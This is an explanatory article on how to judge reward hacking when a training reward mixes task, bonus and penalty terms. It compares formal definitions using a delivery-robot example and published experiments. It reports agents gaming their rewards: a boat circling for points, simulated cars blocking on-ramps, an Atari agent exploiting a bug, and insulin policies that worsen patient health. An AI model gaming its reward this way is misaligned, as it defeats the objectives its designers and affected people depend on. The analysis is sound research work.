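# Which Objective Should Reward Hacking Be Judged Against When the Training Reward Is a Deliberate Mixture?

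## What is a mixed reward, and why does calling something hacking require a second objective?

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward or test that training optimises, but badly on the objective that someone uses to judge the result. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, but none directly for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

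The agent played very well by the game's score, but OpenAI's researchers treated the result as a failure because they, like most people, thought the point of a boat race was to finish it. The reference objective is the objective people judge behaviour against when they call it hacking. Hardly anyone disputes what it is for the boat, but it is harder to identify when designers have deliberately put several things into the reward. For example, a company may score a delivery robot on parcels delivered, add a little for progress and subtract something for energy use. If the robot then piles up progress points and delivers nothing, one person can say that it hacked the reward and another that it did exactly what the company rewarded. They disagree about the reference objective, even though they may agree about everything the robot did.

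### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) acts in an environment. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects along the way:

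G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1, in which case the return is a plain sum of the rewards. Because both the agent and its surroundings can behave randomly, researchers compare policies by their expected return, J_R(π), which is the average return of policy π under reward function R. Optimisation here means adjusting the policy to increase J_R(π).

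A policy has an expected return under any reward function, including those not used in its training. So a researcher can train an agent on one reward and score the same behaviour on another.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model. The reward typically comes once, at the end, for example as a mark for a correct answer. Nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1.

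### What goes into a mixed reward

A mixed reward is a task reward with other terms added, each with a weight:

R = R_task + (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …) − (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)

R_task rewards the task itself, such as delivering a parcel or giving a correct answer. The Bs are bonuses, the Ps are penalties, and w and v are positive weights that the designers choose. The bonuses and penalties together are called the auxiliary terms. Because the return is a sum, J_R(π) is the expected task return plus the weighted bonus returns minus the weighted penalty returns. The total alone does not show which terms it came from, and a high return can consist almost entirely of bonuses.

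Designers add terms to a reward for several reasons, probably most often to speed up learning. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise may match the task perfectly, but an agent that starts by acting at random may learn very little from it because it hardly ever succeeds. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts replace such sparse rewards with denser ones that also reward steps along the way. Adding a term for this purpose, rather than because anyone wants the rewarded thing for itself, is called shaping. The paper quotes a standard textbook that advises designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Designers are less strict in practice, and 92% of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed in the paper had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

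The same researchers asked 30 experts to train an agent in a simple grid world. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, so it was tempting to add a bonus for drinking. Of the experts, 53% wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. Since even experts made this mistake on a toy problem, it is hard to treat the training reward as a reliable record of what its designer wants.

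Other bonuses encourage exploration. Yang and colleagues describe rewards for novel or unfamiliar attempts, and entropy bonuses, which favour policies that keep some randomness so that the agent does not settle too early on one approach. Penalties often concern safety or efficiency. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that must carry a mug across a room and is rewarded for keeping its distance from other objects and penalised for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. A language model can similarly be penalised for long answers, which take more computing time. Developers also add terms for format, style, grammar and readability.

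When developers train an existing language model further, they often also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities drift from their original values. This helps keep the text fluent and discourages strange outputs that an automatic scorer might overrate.

A single reward can combine things the designer wants (an unbroken mug, a short answer) with things included only to help training. The formula does not mark which are which, and the weights are not a reliable guide, since a designer may give a large weight to an intermediate step simply because the agent would otherwise never find it. Yang and colleagues note that developers of language models usually balance aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness with a fixed weighted sum, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the outcome as a blend of partly conflicting objectives. Yang and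 colleagues add that each extra shaping term is one more thing a policy can exploit.

### A delivery robot, judged three ways

Suppose a delivery robot has 20 steps. Delivering its parcel pays 10 and ends the episode. Each entry to a checkpoint on the route pays 2, and each move costs 0.2 for energy. There is no discounting, so the return is

10 × (parcels delivered) + 2 × (checkpoint entries) − 0.2 × (moves).

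Under policy A, the robot passes the checkpoint once and delivers in 10 moves, which earns 10 + 2 − 2 = 10. Under policy B, it circles the checkpoint for all 20 moves, entering it 10 times and never delivering, which earns 20 − 4 = 16. Under policy C, it stands still and earns 0. The table shows how the three policies score under three reference objectives.

| Policy | Full mixed reward | Task reward alone | Task reward minus energy cost |
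|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivers in 10 moves | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| B: circles the checkpoint | 16 | 0 | −4 |
| C: stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's moves are the same in every column, but its ranking depends on the objective. Judged by the full mixed reward, B is the best of the three and there is nothing to object to. On the task reward alone, it scores 0, no better than a robot that never moved. When energy is counted too, B is the worst of the three, because it uses power without earning any task reward.

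*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) counts a change of policy as reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the training reward R and lowers the expected return under an intended reward R\*. A change from A to B meets this definition when R\* is the task reward, because the training return rises from 10 to 16 while the task return falls from 10 to 0. If R\* is R itself, no change of policy can meet the definition, because the same return would have to rise and fall at once. An agent can still do badly on its training reward, but that is a failure to learn, not reward hacking.

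B is an easy case because it counts as a hack under any reference objective that leaves out the checkpoint bonus. It is also not the best policy under the mixed reward. Suppose the checkpoint is one move from the start. Under a policy D, the robot could enter it six times in the first 11 moves and use the remaining nine to deliver the parcel, scoring 10 + 12 − 4 = 18. On the task reward alone, D scores 10, the same as A, so its detour is harmless. On task reward minus energy cost, D scores 6 and A scores 8. Whether a designer should call D a hack therefore depends entirely on whether energy belongs in the reference objective. The designer can't settle that from the training reward, because it includes both energy and checkpoints.

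### The candidates

At least six things can serve as the reference objective for a mixed reward:

- the full training reward, with every term at its given weight;
- the task reward alone, which for the robot means parcels delivered;
- a chosen subset of the terms, such as delivery and energy without checkpoints;
- the designer's unwritten intention, perhaps that parcels arrive promptly and undamaged and that the robot stays out of people's way;
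- the user's request, meaning whatever the person who sent the robot asked it to do;
- the interests of those affected, including people who share the corridor with the robot and never gave it an instruction.

Anyone with a log of the robot's moves can compute its score on the full reward, the task reward or a subset of the terms, but someone has to decide which terms to keep.

The designer's intention is closer to what most people mean when they complain of hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants the house clean and everything where it belongs, but whose reward is for minimising visible clutter. The robot may push things under tables or into the wrong cabinets, and the designer would object despite never having written a rule against it. But a designer's intention is clearest in blatant cases. *Take Goodhart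 Seriously* argues that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write out in full. A designer who first meets policy D may find that they have no view about it. One solution is to write a stand-in for the intention. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives its test environments a performance function that the agent does not see, alongside the reward that it does. Hacking can then be judged by simple arithmetic, but only because the researchers had already decided what counts as good performance.

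A user's request can be either the standard for judging a model's behavior or the objective that gets hacked. It is the standard when someone asks whether a model did what the user told it to do. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) instead treats the prompt as an incomplete statement of what the user wants, so an agent that satisfies the prompt to the letter but violates the intent behind it is hacking the prompt.

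Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, point out that "what a human wants" leaves open both which humans and which of their wants. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they list instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, well-being and the values of a society. An ordinary product can satisfy some of these and not others. Rudner and Toner discuss social media platforms whose recommendation systems optimise for engagement and end up promoting disinformation or extremist content because some users find it engaging. They presume the ideal would be engagement without radicalising anyone. If a company wanted only engagement, its system would do what the designer intended and still fail to serve the public's interests.

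### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Much of the language for these comparisons comes from Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2018 distinguished three descriptions of what a system is for. The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants. The design specification is what the designer builds in, including the reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The underlying worry is older, and Kenton and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Steven Kerr on organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another.

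For the delivery robot, the design specification is the payment of 10, 2 and −0.2 together with the 20-step limit. The revealed specification is what someone would guess from watching policy B alone, namely that the robot is there to guard the checkpoint. The two differ slightly, since B earns 16 and the reward allows at least 18, but nobody would call that shortfall hacking. People object to B because of the gap between the ideal and design specifications. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) draw the same contrast in defining specification gaming, a near-synonym of reward hacking, as meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

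The ideal specification can include more than the task reward. In Rudner and Toner's example, it is itself a mixture: the robot should move a mug within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. A judge who checked only whether the mug had arrived would pass a robot that smashed a vase on the way. The delivery robot's energy penalty may also belong in the ideal specification, if the designer wants to limit energy use, or it may be there only to stop the robot from dawdling during training. Two researchers can accept the distinction between ideal, design and revealed specification, agree on every number in the table, and still disagree about policy D because they include different things in the ideal.

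## What do the formal definitions take as the reference objective?

The formal definitions of reward hacking that researchers have proposed all take the reference objective as an input, so they can't settle on their own whether policy D, the robot that lingers at the checkpoint and then delivers, is a hack. They start from two reward functions, the proxy reward (which the agent trains on) and the true reward (which the researchers say they want), and specify a way in which the two can diverge.

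### Rewards that rank two policies in opposite orders

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if Π contains policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable. A switch that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make them hackable.

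Skalse and colleagues deliberately left out of the definition how training might get from π to π′. Deep reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from optimal and can jump suddenly to new behaviour, so they did not want to assume anything about the path training takes.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, where the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because a selection with a higher proxy reward than another never has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

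Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy and the true reward are hackable. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The rewards are hackable because they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

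The main theorem generalizes this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, where Π is the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may pick their action at random in each state. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. Two rewards are unhackable on Π if and only if at least one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent.

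The paper's abstract gives a shorter version of the theorem, in which one of the rewards must be constant for the two to be unhackable. This omits the case where the rewards are equivalent. For example, a reward and its double are unhackable even if neither is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states the contrapositive, which is easier to apply to mixed rewards. If neither reward is trivial and the two are not equivalent, they are hackable.

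The theorem holds because expected return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the return:

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Each policy is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward is a direction in that space. Policies with equal return under R₁ lie on a flat surface perpendicular to R₁'s direction. If R₂ points in a different direction, its surfaces cut across those of R₁, leaving a wedge of points that are higher on R₁ and lower on R₂. If a policy's point has room around it on every side, a slight change in the policy's action probabilities can move it into the wedge. The wedge is absent only if the two directions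 coincide, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one reward has no direction, which makes it trivial.

The theorem needs only one small region with room on every side, because flat surfaces meet at the same angle everywhere. Excluding policies that training is unlikely to produce therefore doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when Π is limited to policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies.

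Finite sets of policies are different because their points are isolated. For any finite set and any reward R₁, Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial R₂ exists that is unhackable with respect to R₁ and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns R₁ into −R₁ and stops when two policies that R₁ ranks differently first tie, which does not count as a reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. Without it, the result fails for any set of two policies, because any two non-trivial rewards either agree on their order or reverse it.

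This result covers the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state, because they form a finite set. However, it only guarantees that some unhackable partner exists. A designer who has already written a task reward and a bonus can't assume that their sum is such a partner.

### Almost any bonus makes a hackable pair

Let R₁ be a task reward T, and let R₂ be T + wB, where B is a bonus with weight w. The return of a policy π under R₂ is then J_T(π) + w·J_B(π). If neither R₁ nor R₂ is trivial, the theorem implies that they are hackable relative to each other unless adding the bonus leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

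Few bonuses do that. According to a result that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- moving reward between the possible next states without changing its average for any state and action;
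- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a move from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state.

So a bonus of 3 per parcel delivered would be safe, because it only scales up the task reward. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), an added term preserves the ranking for every task reward only if all policies are optimal under that term alone, which means they all collect the same expected amount of it. The delivery robot's checkpoint bonus fails this test because policy A collects 2, policy B collects 20 and policy C, which stands still, collects nothing.

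Making the bonus small doesn't help either. If the designers cut it from 2 to 0.01 per entry and drop the energy cost, policy A, which always delivers and passes the checkpoint once, earns 10.01. A careless variant of policy D that enters the checkpoint six times and then delivers 99.6% of the time earns 9.96 + 0.06 = 10.02. Moving from A to this variant raises the mixed return by 0.01 and lowers the task return by 0.04, so the pair is hackable, although few people would call it reward hacking if one parcel in 250 went undelivered.

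Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a pair of rewards is hackable. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the true return changes by less than some tolerance ε. This would excuse the careless variant of D, but applying the tolerance requires first deciding which of the two rewards is the true one.

### Neither reward is marked as the true one

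Hackability can't supply that label because it is symmetric. Swapping R₁ with R₂ and π with π′ in the definition gives the same two inequalities.

For the delivery robot, a change from A to B raises the mixed return and lowers the task return. This looks like hacking if the task reward is the true one. But suppose the checkpoint is a security post, and the company set the bonus to match exactly how much it values visits relative to deliveries. Then the mixed reward is the true one, and the worrying change is from B to A, because a robot trained on deliveries alone would raise its training return by no longer visiting the checkpoint. Either change shows that this pair of rewards is hackable.

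Skalse and colleagues call the symmetry counter-intuitive, because they set out to study proxies and true rewards. They considered looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises, but this changes nothing, because any two policies that make a pair of rewards hackable form such a sequence when put in the right order. The definition in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* has a direction only because one reward is designated as the intended one before the test begins.

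The symmetry also limits what one can conclude from the theorem. Skalse and colleagues consider a reward for a narrow task as a proxy for a reward that captures broad human values. Because the two will invariably be hackable, they suggest that reward functions must encode broad values or risk being hacked. The mathematics would be identical if the narrow task were the true objective and human values were the proxy. There are good reasons to treat human values as the true objective, but those reasons are moral and don't come from the theorem.

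### Falling below a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find hackability too restrictive, because practically no proxy in use is equivalent to the true reward. They want a definition that excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Optimising the negative of the true reward, for example, makes matters worse, but it would be odd to call that hacking. They also want the definition to set a threshold of true reward below which behaviour counts as hacking. They get both from a base policy that exists before optimisation, such as typical human driving.

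Let μ_base(s, a) be the share of its (discounted) time that the base policy spends taking action a in state s, and let J be the return rescaled to an average reward per step. A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

E[ (R̃ − J_R̃(π_base)) / σ_R̃ × (R − J_R(π_base)) / σ_R ] = r, with r > 0,

where the average E runs over states and actions drawn from μ_base, and σ_R̃ and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards over those same states and actions. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed over what the base policy does. A policy π optimised for R̃ is then reward hacking if

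J_R(π) < J_R(π_base).

The proxy itself is hackable if this inequality holds for some policy that is optimal under R̃.

In their traffic example, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Speed is a reasonable proxy when people drive as they normally do, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy trained on this proxy uses the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moves freely, which raises the average speed, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The median true reward fell to about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy.

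The same set-up gives a guarantee. For any policy π that does only things the base policy sometimes does (so μ_π(s, a) = 0 wherever μ_base(s, a) = 0), their Theorem 5.1 is

[J_R(π) − J_R(π_base)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J_R̃(π) − J_R̃(π_base)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)] }.

The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The right side is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, minus a penalty, all divided by r. The χ² divergence in the penalty is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over what π does, so it is large when π often does things that the base policy rarely does. The penalty also shrinks as the correlation r rises, because its factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.87 when r is 0.5 to 0.44 when r is 0.9. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, the true reward must have risen too.

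To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues standardise both rewards and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Its mean can be higher under π, and the optimiser may be exploiting that, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean cannot exceed the penalty term. Any gain in the proxy beyond the penalty term must come from the true reward.

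In the traffic simulator, training with a penalty of this kind brought the median true reward to −1,150, better than the base policy's. The bound is not always so useful. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards using only familiar actions, yet the bound's right-hand side is never positive. The bound also gives no information about policy B if the base policy is A, because B turns back to the checkpoint and A never does.

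### What happens when the labels trade places

Swapping which of two rewards is treated as the true one doesn't change their correlation, but it can reverse the result of the test for hacking, because only the true reward sets the threshold.

The base policy for the delivery robot here is policy A. The robot's episodes are short and undiscounted, unlike those in the paper, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Over A's ten moves, the mixed reward and the task reward have a correlation of 0.98 because the reward for delivery dominates both. Policy B has a return of 0 on the task reward and 16 on the mixed reward, while A has 10 on each. B is therefore hacking if the task reward is the true one, but an improvement if the mixed reward is.

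The exchange can even make plain delivery count as reward hacking. Let the base policy be D, under which the two rewards have a correlation of 0.91. Suppose the mixed reward is the true one, and engineers train a new policy on the task reward alone. Policy A, which just takes the parcel straight to the customer, is optimal for the task reward. It scores 10 on the mixed reward, while D scores 18, so A is reward hacking by this definition.

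If no route to the customer is shorter than A's, the best policy under the mixed reward is D, which always delivers. So with A as the base and the task reward as the true one, B hacks the mixed reward, but the mixed reward is not "hackable", because hackability depends on what optimal policies do. This is awkward because training often produces policies like B that are good but not optimal.

### What the threshold misses

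Whether a policy counts as hacking under this definition depends on the base policy, which someone has to choose. Suppose the reference objective is the task reward minus the energy cost, on which A scores 8 and D scores 6. Relative to A, D is hacking. Now replace A with a clumsier base policy that follows the same route but loses the parcel three times in ten. It scores 7 − 2 = 5, so D is no longer hacking. Yet D still spends ten of its 20 moves shuttling in and out of the checkpoint for the bonus, which is the kind of behaviour people complain about. With a weak enough base policy, the definition can miss a great deal of this behaviour, as long as the optimised policy does the task competently in its remaining time.

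A very good base policy creates the opposite problem, because a policy can perform worse than it without doing any harm, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They add that a single baseline provides no scale, so the definition doesn't distinguish a policy that is barely worse than the base from one that is far worse.

Marklund and colleagues review other baselines that researchers have used, including the best and worst achievable returns, the return from doing nothing and the return from acting at random. Each would change the threshold for what counts as reward hacking by the robot. Policy B is no worse than doing nothing on the task reward alone, since both score 0, but it is worse once energy is counted.

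*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a proxy as misspecified when the policy that is optimal for it falls short of the best achievable true return. If energy counts in the true reward, this definition catches D whatever the base policy, because A scores higher. If only deliveries count, D passes despite its shuttling, because it reaches the optimum of 10. A threshold on the true return can penalise time spent on a bonus only if that time lowers the true return.

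Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also apply both earlier definitions to a set of two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy, where the definitions are nearly equivalent. If the optimised policy has the higher proxy return, the rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense exactly when that policy has the lower true return. This is also Laidlaw and colleagues' test. Much of the practical difference between the definitions therefore comes from how many policies are compared under each.

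### A gap at a single state and action

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does without a comparison of policies. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when there is a state s and an action a such that

R̂(s, a) ≫ R\*(s, a),

where R̂ is the proxy and R\* is the true reward. An agent that optimises R̂ may then end up with a policy that does well on R̂ and poorly on R\*. The difference Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R\*(s, a) is the reward gap.

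This definition works badly for mixed rewards. If the proxy is T + wB − vP and the true reward is the task reward T, the gap is wB − vP. Under the definition, there is reward hacking wherever the designers give a large bonus without a comparable penalty, even if the agent never goes there or the bonus leads it to a better policy, as intended. The delivery robot's gap on entering the checkpoint is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 under both policy A, which passes through once on its way to the customer, and policy B.

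The definition is also sensitive to reward changes that don't affect behaviour. Doubling the task reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it creates a gap of 10 at the customer's door. Potential shaping also preserves the ranking, but large values of Φ create gaps elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the related idea that a good proxy never differs from the true reward by more than a constant. They found that in many realistic cases the two can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

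Singha also gives a measure of misalignment that does depend on the policy, the average size of the gap over the states and actions that a policy visits. With the task reward as the true one, the delivery robot's average gap per move is 0.36 for policy A, 0.68 for D and 1.0 for B, which is a sensible order. But policy C, which stands still, receives zero reward under both, so its average gap is 0 and it counts as perfectly aligned.

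A pointwise comparison may be more useful for finding where a reward needs repair than for deciding whether an agent has hacked it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy overly optimistic if it is at least as high as the true reward for every move. If the task reward is the true reward, adding bonuses and no penalties always produces an overly optimistic proxy. They think over-optimism covers most known examples of reward hacking, and they use it to decide which reward values to correct first, but they don't treat it as proof that the agent did anything wrong.

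### Policy B under each definition

The table applies all three definitions to policy B. The training reward is always the full mixed reward. Policy A is the other policy in the pair for Skalse and colleagues' definition and the base policy for Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

| Reference objective | A's return | B's return | Do the two rewards rank A and B oppositely? (Skalse) | Does B fall below A? (Laidlaw) | Gap on entering the checkpoint (Singha) |
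|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1.8 |
| Task reward minus energy cost | 8 | −4 | Yes | Yes | 2.0 |
| Task reward plus checkpoint bonus | 12 | 20 | No | No | −0.2 |
| Full mixed reward | 10 | 16 | No | No | 0 |

The definitions agree within each row, if a gap of about 2 counts as large. The verdict changes between the second row and the third, which adds the checkpoint bonus to the reference objective. So for an agent as blatant as B, the reward a researcher treats as true matters much more than the definition they adopt.

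For subtler behaviour, the other inputs matter too. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires a set of policies and perhaps a tolerance. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires a base policy, and Singha's requires a common scale for the two rewards and a threshold for what counts as a large gap. A researcher can defend many of these choices on technical grounds, for instance by taking as the base policy whatever was running before training began. But before applying any of the three definitions, the researcher has to decide whether visits to the checkpoint are part of what the company wants, which is not a technical question.

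## How do experimenters decide which reward is the true one?

Researchers who study reward hacking in controlled experiments usually write both rewards themselves. They train an agent on the proxy, score its behaviour on the true reward and report how far the two rewards diverge. This makes hacking measurable, but the true reward is usually a mixture too, whose terms and weights the researchers also chose. With different terms or weights, some of their examples of reward hacking would count as good behaviour.

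### Nine proxies in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses four test environments: a highway where a few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers, a COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and a patient with type 1 diabetes. It defines nine proxy rewards for these environments and sorts them into three types. A misweighted proxy covers the same considerations as the true reward but weights them differently. A proxy with an ontological error uses different considerations to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures something over too small an area or period, such as speeds on highways but not local streets.

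For each proxy, they trained neural networks of increasing size and checked whether the true reward fell. They used the term "phase transition" for a sudden fall that came with a visible change in behaviour.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy | Type | True reward falls? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
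| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalises health cost too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
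| Atari | Points, smooth movement | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Atari | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Low treatment cost | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. Every true reward in the table is a mixture. Even treatment cost is the price of insulin plus the price of hospital visits.

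In the COVID environment, whether the agent's policy counts as a failure depends on one term, political cost. Each simulated day, the agent sees test results and then tightens, loosens or keeps the current stage of social distancing. The proxy combines infections with the severity of the restrictions, and the true reward adds the political cost. Pan and colleagues found that a larger network tightened restrictions earlier than a smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They count this policy as a failure, though it was good for health and the economy, because strict rules may cause unrest when few people are visibly ill. That concern is reasonable, but a public health agency might well leave the politics to someone else and adopt the policy.

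Laidlaw and colleagues later used a proxy with the same omission. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reuses their set-up and lists the weights. The proxy gives a weight of 10 to infections, 0.1 to keeping restrictions at a low stage and 0.01 to changing stages smoothly. The true reward has the same three terms plus a political cost with a weight of 10. (The weights alone don't show how much each term matters, because the terms may be on different scales.) Without the political cost, the true reward would be identical to the proxy, and no policy could hack the proxy.

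Pan and colleagues classify the missing political cost as an ontological error. But leaving a term out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so one could equally call the omission an extreme misweighting.

The Atari proxy, by contrast, contains a term that its true reward lacks, a penalty for shooting. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores by destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew better, survived much longer and picked up points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy and the true reward were well aligned.

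Some of these agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level while the game keeps running, so they earned a high reward for peaceful survival without going anywhere. Most people would call this a hack, but it isn't among the five cases of misalignment, presumably because the table shows the trend across network sizes rather than the behaviour of individual agents.

The count also depends on what the researchers vary. The table lists no misalignment for the Atari proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. But when Pan and colleagues varied the length of training instead of the size of the network, the true reward first rose and then fell. In describing that test, they also give a different true reward, based on staying alive and moving smoothly instead of scoring points.

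### The glucose simulator, with the roles reversed

The glucose environment is the clearest case of disagreement about the true reward, because two groups of researchers used the same simulator and made opposite choices. Every five minutes, the agent reads a simulated patient's glucose sensor and decides how much insulin to give. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia).

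Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimise a medical measure of the patient's health risk, but judged them on the expected cost of the treatment. They argue that a poorer patient may choose the cheapest treatment plan over the safest one, so from that patient's point of view cost is the true reward. They priced an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones did, but they used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall, which the paper counts as misalignment.

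Its text states explicitly that cost is the true reward, but its summary table is confusing. The table gives the objective as minimising health risk, yet describes the proxy as using risk in place of cost, which wouldn't be an error if risk were the objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues credit the environment to Pan and colleagues but swap the roles of the two rewards. Their true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and their proxy prioritises the monetary cost of insulin. They describe both rewards only in words. According to Liu and colleagues, the proxy consists only of expected patient cost, and the true reward only of a measure named magni_bg. The proxy therefore trades health against cost only insofar as poor health is expensive.

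The name magni_bg suggests the Magni risk function, which *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives as

risk(g) = 10 × [c₁ × ((log g)^c₂ − c₃)]²,

where g is the blood glucose level and the three c's are constants. The risk is zero at one ideal level and rises on both sides of it. As *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the usual constants penalise low glucose more severely than high glucose. So even a true reward with a single term can contain a judgement about how bad one kind of harm is compared with another.

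Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy, which imitates a conventional insulin controller, had a true return of −72.6 thousand. Training on the cost proxy with no penalty for departing from the base policy lowered the true return to −599.0 thousand. Training directly on the health measure gave −43.4 thousand.

Suppose a policy uses less insulin and lowers the total cost of treatment but increases the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues count this as an improvement because their true reward has gone up. Laidlaw and colleagues count it as reward hacking if the policy was trained on cost and its health return is below −72.6 thousand. They also disagree about a policy that spends more on insulin to make the patient safer, which Pan and colleagues count as misaligned and Laidlaw and colleagues would count as an improvement.

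Laidlaw and colleagues' verdict on the policy that scored −599.0 thousand is much easier to defend. Few patients, rich or poor, would want a treatment that saves money by making their health so much worse. Pan and colleagues' two prices might not even reflect the harm. Withholding insulin reduces spending on insulin and makes hypoglycaemia less likely, so if the measure contains only those two costs, a patient with dangerously high glucose looks cheap to treat.

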